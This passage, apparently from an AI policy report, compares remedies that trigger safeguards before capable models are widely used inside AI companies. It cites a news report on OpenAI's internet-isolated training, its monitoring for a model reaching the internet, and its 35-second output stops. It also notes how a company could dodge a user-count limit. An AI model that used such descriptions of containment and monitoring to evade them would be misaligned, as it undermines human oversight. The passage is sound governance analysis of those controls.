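The simplest remedy is to require some safeguards before a company opens any sufficiently capable model to most of its staff, regardless of how fast research is moving. OpenAI has moved in this direction. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes safeguards that OpenAI published on 18 November for the research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. Training takes place without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects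 that a model has reached the internet anyway. OpenAI can also stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction.

A company can check whether these measures are in place without knowing how much the model speeds up research. It still has to decide which models are capable enough to need them and how many users count as wide use. It could stay under a limit on users by giving the model only to one small team, which is a problem if that team is building the model's successor. Limiting what the model may access would address this better than limiting the number of users.

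Under this remedy, the company applies the safeguards to every model, including those that turn out to do little for research. There are no false alarms in the ordinary sense, because the remedy does not depend on detecting anything. The burden is reasonable for monitoring and logs, but much too great for a long pause.

### The remedies compared

The table uses the same timeline, in which waiting for a confirmed doubling means acting in month 13.

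| Remedy | When it fires | Main discretion left to the company | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years' progress in 18 months | Month 24 | What counts as software progress and as AI's doing | Fast progress from human research |
| One year's progress in six months | Month 12 | The same | A lucky reading, about one in twenty |
| Test of autonomous research tasks | Before use | Choosing and replacing the tasks | A model that passes but helps little |
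| Forecast of a doubling | About month 3, if the forecast is good | How likely and how soon | A speed-up that never comes |
| Alert threshold based on planned use | Before wide use | The response, and moving the threshold | An unnecessary assessment |
| Model handles a quarter of research time | Month 1.5 | Defining and measuring use | Heavy use with poor results |
| Trigger met unless the company shows otherwise | Month 0 | Whether its own argument is good enough | Any model it cannot clear |
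| Safeguards before wide internal use | Before wide use | Which models and uses count | None, but every model bears the cost |
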